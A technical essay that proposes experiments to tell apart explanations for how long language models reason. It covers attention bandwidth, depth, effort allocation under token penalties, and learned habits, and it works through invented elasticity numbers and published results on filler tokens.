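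The number of reasoning tokens can still vary at a given effort level, as it did for GPT-5.2 in experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues. The fact that a model has an effort setting doesn't show what causes this variation.

### Models without this training

Transformers can learn to allocate reasoning, at least coarsely, but in these experiments they needed modified training to do so. Zhang and colleagues started with a model that almost never skipped its reasoning, so they forced half of the training responses to skip it. With ordinary GRPO, which had no forced responses, the model never learned to skip reasoning. Its average response length on MATH-500 fell to about 3,500 tokens and then began to rise again, whereas with forced responses it fell below 2,000.

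Reward training can therefore fail to teach a model a useful way of saving tokens because the model never tries it. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were not trained to choose a mode, and only experiments on those models can show whether they still adjust their reasoning to the expected gain.

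## Experiments that would separate the explanations

To find out why a model reasons at length, an experimenter has to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. Six experiments could do this. Researchers have already run versions of one, which uses meaningless filler. The other five are proposals, though parts of them resemble published studies.

### Crossing load with token price

In the first experiment, the model gets a list of sixty rearrangements of ten cups, each of which moves every cup. In the low-load version it must report where one cup ends up, and in the high-load version it must report where all ten do. Both versions have sixty operations in sequence, but the model must keep track of 3.3 bits in the first and 21.8 bits in the second. Ordinary swaps would work less well because most of them leave any given cup in place, so following one cup would also take fewer operations.

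The experimenter gives the model every problem at several prices per token and records accuracy and reasoning length. If the prompt states the price, a control prompt states a similar price for something irrelevant, such as images. The main confound is that arrangements of more cups take more tokens to write. Counting written steps as well as tokens helps, but fine-tuning the model to write each arrangement as a single token would be cleaner. Three cups have 6 arrangements and five have 120, so the information needed to specify an arrangement would rise from 2.6 to 6.9 bits while its written length stayed at one token.

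The model must also have learned to respond to the token penalty. DeepSeek-R1 had not when it ignored the budgets in its prompts. Inkling, an open-weight model, is a better candidate. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* describes an effort setting that takes any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. According to Raschka, who writes about model architectures, Inkling's training combined a message stating the effort level with a penalty per token. The experimenter would still need to know which penalty went with which effort level.

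In the closest published comparison, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort settings on the same tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. They conclude that effort works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model adapts to the task. If so, changing the setting should change reasoning length by the same proportion at low and high load. Their benchmarks cannot test this prediction because they don't vary load separately from difficulty.

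### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that doubling the price cuts the average length from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens at low load and from 6,000 to 5,000 at high load, with the same accuracy in all four conditions. The price elasticity of length is

$$E = \frac{\ln(L_2/L_1)}{\ln(P_2/P_1)}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths at prices $P_1$ and $P_2$. It comes to ln(0.5)/ln 2 = −1.0 at low load and ln(0.833)/ln 2, or about −0.26, at high load.

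When load is low, penalizing tokens shortens the reasoning, which suggests deliberate allocation of effort. When load is high, the same penalty shortens it less, which suggests that the model is already close to the fewest tokens with which it can solve the problem.

Two prices are not enough to establish a minimum. One possibility is that length consists of a floor *m*, which the price cannot change, and a part that shrinks in proportion to the price:

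$$L = m + \frac{c}{P}$$

The invented numbers then imply a floor of 4,000 tokens at high load and none at low load. Another possibility is that there is no floor and the elasticity at high load is always −0.26. Higher prices would separate the two:

| Price | Low load | High load, floor of 4,000 | High load, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Doubled | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
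| Four times | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4,167 |
| Eight times | 500 | 4,250 | 3,472 |

A floor on reasoning length can also come from habit. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making words such as "wait" and "hmm" less likely saved a small reasoning model about 1,000 tokens per response at every difficulty level, with little loss of accuracy. A model that has never learned to leave such text out may keep writing it however heavily length is penalized. To test for this, the experimenter could also train the model on solutions shorter than the apparent floor. Accuracy should drop sharply if the floor reflects a limit, and hardly at all if it reflects a habit.

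### Why accuracy has to stay fixed

The model could also produce the same average lengths by giving up on some problems. Suppose that at the doubled price, it gives up immediately on one in six high-load problems and still writes 6,000 tokens on each of the rest. Its average length is again 5,000 tokens, but its accuracy falls from, say, 90% to 75%, and its completed solutions are as long as before.

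A high penalty per token makes a model more likely to give up, since writing a solution is worthwhile only if the total penalty is smaller than the reward for a correct answer. *PACE* (2026) derives a limit of this kind for training, in which the highest workable penalty is inversely proportional to the minimum length of a solution. If a solution takes at least 4,000 tokens, the penalty has to stay below 25 percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens, even if the solution is certain to be right.

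A model that allocates effort well will usually lose some accuracy when the penalty per token rises. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows that under a fixed penalty per token, the best length is always shorter than the length that maximizes accuracy. In the invented example, accuracy at low load stayed the same although length halved. The 2,000 tokens that disappeared had therefore added nothing to accuracy, and the model had been wasting them at the original penalty. The change shows that length depends on the penalty, but not that the original length was a good choice.

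The experimenter can account for accuracy in two ways. One is to measure accuracy over a range of reasoning lengths in each condition and compare the lengths needed to reach, say, 90%. The other is to compare lengths only on problems that the model solves reliably in every condition.

Sun and colleagues use a version of the second method. On mathematics and science questions, they count a question as solved if at least one of ten or four attempts succeeds, so a solved question could have a success rate of 20% at one setting and 100% at another. Requiring nine successes out of ten would be stricter, but it would also select easier problems, where a minimum is least likely to bind.

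### Restating the current state

If a model writes more because it has trouble finding the current state in a long text, restating that state should shorten its reasoning. To test this, a program inserts the correct current arrangement every *k* steps (for example, 10 or 40) while the model works through a list of rearrangements. In the control condition, the program inserts irrelevant text of the same length at the same places. The measures are accuracy and the number of tokens the model itself writes.

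In the earlier dilution example, the line with the current state had a weight of about 0.51 after 1,000 steps of 20 tokens each. A second copy would raise the combined weight to about 0.68, whereas irrelevant text would leave it almost unchanged. The experiment needs long problems because after only 60 steps, a single copy still has a weight of 0.91.

The main confound is that a correct line also repairs earlier mistakes, which should raise accuracy under any explanation. A third condition therefore repeats the model's own latest line, right or wrong, which makes the state easier to find without correcting it. Zou and Tang made a similarly matched comparison by moving the same traces from after the context to before it, although they mainly measured accuracy.

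A restated line might also shorten the text by making further checks seem less worthwhile. To test this, the experimenter can label the same correct lines "verified" in some runs and "unverified" in others. The label should make little difference to how easily attention finds a line, but a model that allocates effort should check less after a line labeled "verified".

### Changing attention to earlier reasoning

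In an open-weight model, the experimenter can change attention directly. Adding δ to a line's attention scores multiplies its weight relative to all other text by $e^{\delta}$. Adding ln 4 (about 1.4) would raise a weight of 0.51 to 0.81, and subtracting it would lower the same weight to 0.21. The experimenter then measures how many tokens the model needs to reach a given accuracy.

The sham condition changes attention to a line that the next step does not need. The experimenter should choose the size of this change so that it alters the attention heads' output as much as the real intervention does. Using the same δ would not be a fair comparison, because it would raise a weight of 0.001 only to about 0.004.

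The main confound is that attention also carries cues about style. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that blocking attention to the opening word of a trace removed at least half of the difference in length between traces with two kinds of opening. Experiments should therefore change attention only to the lines that record the state. Zhang, Tian and Zhang showed that steering attention toward the question and the current plan can raise accuracy, but they did not show whether it shortens the reasoning.

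### Misleading signs of difficulty

In the fourth experiment, the model gets the same problem with different statements about its difficulty: that 95% of students solved it, that 30% did, or that almost nobody did. A control version instead includes an irrelevant fact of the same length. The experimenter records reasoning length, accuracy, and when the correct answer first appears. The last measurement helps distinguish more work on the problem from more checking afterwards.

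A habit of writing more after certain words would also lengthen responses to problems labelled as hard, so longer responses alone are not enough to support the allocation account. A model that estimates the value of further reasoning should correct its initial estimate as it works, and it might write less when told that almost nobody solves the problem. If the prompt adds that the stated success rates are random, they should stop affecting the length of that model's response, whereas a learned association between words and length could persist.

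The main confound is that the model may read the label as a request for a short or long answer. Percentages are less likely to have this effect than phrases such as "quick question". The experimenter can also ask the model separately how long an answer each version calls for, and drop the versions that differ.

### Training matched models

Comparing existing models of different sizes can't isolate one limit, because the models differ in too many other ways. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a length penalty shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's output much more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. This is consistent with the smaller model needing a longer minimum output, but doesn't show why it would.

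A better test would train small transformers from scratch on the cup puzzles, starting with solutions that cover many step sizes, including the whole problem in one step. Reward training would then let each model settle on its own length. The models would form three sets, each with one difference:

- To change attention bandwidth, narrow the value vectors and leave the queries and keys alone. In a layer 768 numbers wide, each value entry uses 2 × 768 weights, as does each unit of the feed-forward part. Cutting twelve heads from 64 entries to 8 removes 672 entries, and adding 672 feed-forward units keeps the number of weights the same.
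- To change depth, add layers with only a feed-forward part, because ordinary layers would bring more attention heads as well. This may understate the benefit of depth if each operation needs its own lookup.
- To change the token price, start from identical weights and change only the penalty in reward training. AdaptThink did something close to this with its bonus for skipping the reasoning.

The experiment measures the step size each model chooses and its accuracy when the experimenter sets the step size. The main confound is ease of learning, since a narrow model may write small steps only because it never learned larger ones. To control for this, each design should be trained from several random starts until accuracy at every step size stops improving.

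### Replacing reasoning with filler

Written reasoning stores intermediate results and gives the network more positions at which to compute. Filler, such as a row of dots, provides only the extra positions. It does not add sequential depth, because a result from a high layer can return to the bottom layer only if it is written out as text.

The experiment compares the model's answers when it responds immediately, after filler, and after its own reasoning. The filler is as long as the reasoning. The experiment should include a parallel task, such as finding three numbers that sum to zero, and a serial one, such as the cup puzzle. In a further condition, the model may continue reasoning after the filler, and the experimenter measures how much reasoning it adds.

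*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early experiment that replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 sampled chains. Commercial models of the time gained nothing from this filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can benefit from it. A model with 34 million parameters, trained on a three-number search in which only the last digit of each sum counts, reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them, accuracy remained low even with five times as much training.

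The dots can help because their positions can add different pairs of numbers at the same time, and the next layer can check whether a third number completes each sum. But the model learned this only when its training also included worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel, not solutions in which each step depended on earlier results. In theory, even a large number of dots leaves a fixed-depth transformer within TC⁰, so dots should not let it solve cup puzzles of every length.

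Some larger models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, mostly on short chains of facts or sums. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic. The effects varied widely:

| Study | Model and task | Without filler | With filler |
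|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3, system of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3, adding two recalled facts | 21% | 24% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2, system of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, nested arithmetic | 46% | 57% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, four-digit multiplication | 72% | 82% |
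| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2, nested arithmetic | 35% | 33% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | GPT-5.2, four-digit multiplication | 33% | 31% |

Brauer and colleagues also examined the network's computation at the dots. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as in an immediate answer, but spread over more positions. This suggests that filler relieves a shortage of room for parallel computation, including attention, without adding sequential passes. When they replaced the stored keys and values at the dots with those from another question, 35% of the answers changed. Only 6% changed to the other question's answer, but that answer became much more probable on average. The dots therefore carried information about the particular problem.

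However, a gain from filler doesn't always come from extra computation, because filler also changes the positions of later tokens and the distribution of attention. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication tests, the gain persisted even when the filler could not attend to the question. In another model, filler made of ordinary words reduced accuracy almost to zero because the model abandoned the required answer format. An experiment therefore also needs one control with filler that cannot attend to the question and another with filler placed before the question. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit on Brauer and colleagues' tasks.

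The filler text must also be the same for every problem. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses invented tokens that models learn to reason with. These tokens would not work as filler because they can carry information, even though people can't read them.

On a broader set of benchmarks, *Think Fast* reports practically no effect of filler, while repeating the question modestly helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. Tokens in the second copy of the question can attend to all of the first, so this result fits a limit on when information becomes available better than a general shortage of computation. Baherwani and colleagues also note that filler helped much less than written reasoning. On their tasks, most of the benefit of reasoning must therefore come from the information recorded in the text or from the sequential passes that the record allows.

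### Predictions of the four accounts

The table shows what each account predicts if it is the whole explanation.

| Experiment | Attention limit | Depth limit | Allocation | Training habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load and price | Longer at high load, where length resists the price; accuracy falls if the text is forced to be shorter | Similar number of steps at both loads, with equal resistance to the price; accuracy falls if the text is forced to be shorter | Shorter at a higher price, especially where tokens add little; accuracy falls slightly | Usual format, with a weak or uniform response to the price; accuracy survives cuts to unnecessary text |
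| Restated state | Shorter and more accurate; irrelevant text has the opposite effect | Similar length; accuracy rises only through corrected mistakes | Shorter if the model trusts the line; accuracy is stable or higher | Similar length; accuracy rises through corrected mistakes |
| Changed attention | Sharper attention gives shorter text or higher accuracy; weaker attention does the reverse | Similar length; accuracy falls if the state becomes unavailable | Length changes only if the expected gain does; accuracy may change | Similar length; accuracy may change |
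| Misleading signs | No change in length or accuracy | No change in length or accuracy | Length follows the sign at first, then the problem; accuracy changes little | Length follows the sign throughout; accuracy falls if needed steps disappear |
| Matched models | Wider value vectors allow fewer steps at equal accuracy | More layers allow fewer steps at equal accuracy | A lower price gives longer text, and higher accuracy where more steps help | Length follows the training examples in all three sets; accuracy may differ |
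| Filler | Less text afterwards; accuracy rises on parallel tasks | As much text afterwards; no gain in accuracy on long serial tasks | Less text afterwards only if filler improves the chance of success; accuracy falls if filler replaces useful text | Usual text afterwards; accuracy is the same with filler as with reasoning |

Some of the predictions overlap, so no single row separates all four accounts. For example, the test with misleading signs can't show which architectural limit applies, but the test with matched models can.

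### An independent measure of bandwidth

If a researcher estimates bandwidth from reasoning length, the attention-limit account can fit any result, because the estimate only restates the length and can't be used to explain it. Specifying a rearrangement that moves all ten cups takes about 20.35 bits, so specifying all sixty rearrangements takes about 1,221 bits. A model that solves the problem in 120 steps would seem to have a bandwidth of 10.2 bits per step, and one that takes 240 steps would seem to have a bandwidth of 5.1.

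A separate test could measure how many bits the model can use per step. Researchers would have the model immediately answer questions that depend on a known number of bits, and raise that number until accuracy falls. The questions should require few sequential operations, so that the test does not measure depth instead. If the model can use 15 bits per step, it should need at least 82 steps for the sixty rearrangements. If training reduced the number of steps to 60 with no loss of accuracy, the 15-bit estimate or the account would be wrong.

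Guo and colleagues attribute about 89% of the rise in errors that their model requires to falling attention on the relevant earlier text, but they did not measure that fall independently.

### How to read a mixed result

A mixed result is likely, because an attention limit can set a minimum length while a penalty on tokens determines how much the model writes beyond it. In the invented example with a floor, 4,000 of the 6,000 tokens at high load would be the minimum, and the other 2,000 would depend on the penalty. Reporting both amounts would be more informative than choosing one explanation.

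The other experiments can then identify the cause of the floor. If wider value vectors lower it, attention bandwidth is at least part of the cause. If only extra layers lower it, depth is the better explanation. If changing only the training examples lowers it, the floor was partly learned.

If a length penalty doesn't change reasoning length at either load, the result will be hard to interpret, because the model might not have processed the penalty as intended. The experiment should therefore include easy problems on which the model's reasoning contains obviously unnecessary text. If the model doesn't shorten its reasoning even on those, the manipulation has failed, and the result isn't evidence about limits.

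### Practical requirements

Each problem needs many samples because length varies widely between attempts. If the standard deviation is 2,000 tokens, the difference between two averages of five attempts has a standard error of about 1,265 tokens, which is larger than the 1,000-token drop in the example. With 200 attempts at each price, the standard error falls to 200 tokens. These attempts should cover many problems, with each problem tested at every price. Sun and colleagues ran most of their agent tasks once per effort setting. In a follow-up with four runs, tasks succeeded at low effort and failed at high effort about as often as expected by chance.

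Output limits can hide an effect of price. Suppose half of the high-load solutions take 4,000 tokens and half take 8,000, and doubling the price shortens the long ones to 6,000. The average falls from 6,000 to 5,000. With a 6,000-token output limit, the average would be 5,000 at both prices, and the elasticity would appear to be zero. Thinking Machines warns that higher effort may need a larger output limit. Researchers should set the limit well above the longest expected response and report how many responses reach it.

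Closed models often hide their reasoning and report only the number of tokens, which is enough for a basic version of the experiments on price and misleading signs. Researchers need open-weight models to count steps, insert a state in the middle of the reasoning or change attention.

Token counts should also cover the whole task, because work can move from the reasoning text into a longer series of actions. When Sun and colleagues turned off reasoning in GPT-5.6-luna, it averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Experimenters should also check both the effort and thinking settings. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that these are separate in the interface it tested, and that turning thinking off requires an explicit request.

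Researchers should record their predictions before collecting data, including the smallest effect that would count against each explanation. Guo and colleagues set their threshold for fine-tuning at about five points, which is roughly the average gain their study found from telling the models the correct depth. Because that threshold depends on the study's own results, comparing an effect against it gives weaker evidence than using a threshold chosen beforehand.

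The plan should also specify how to measure uncertainty. *The Price of Thinking* registered a comparison of cost per correct answer, which was higher at high effort, but did not register a separate interval for it. For the experiment on load and price, the record should include the expected elasticities, the largest accuracy difference that will count as equal, and the predicted reasoning lengths at a third price.
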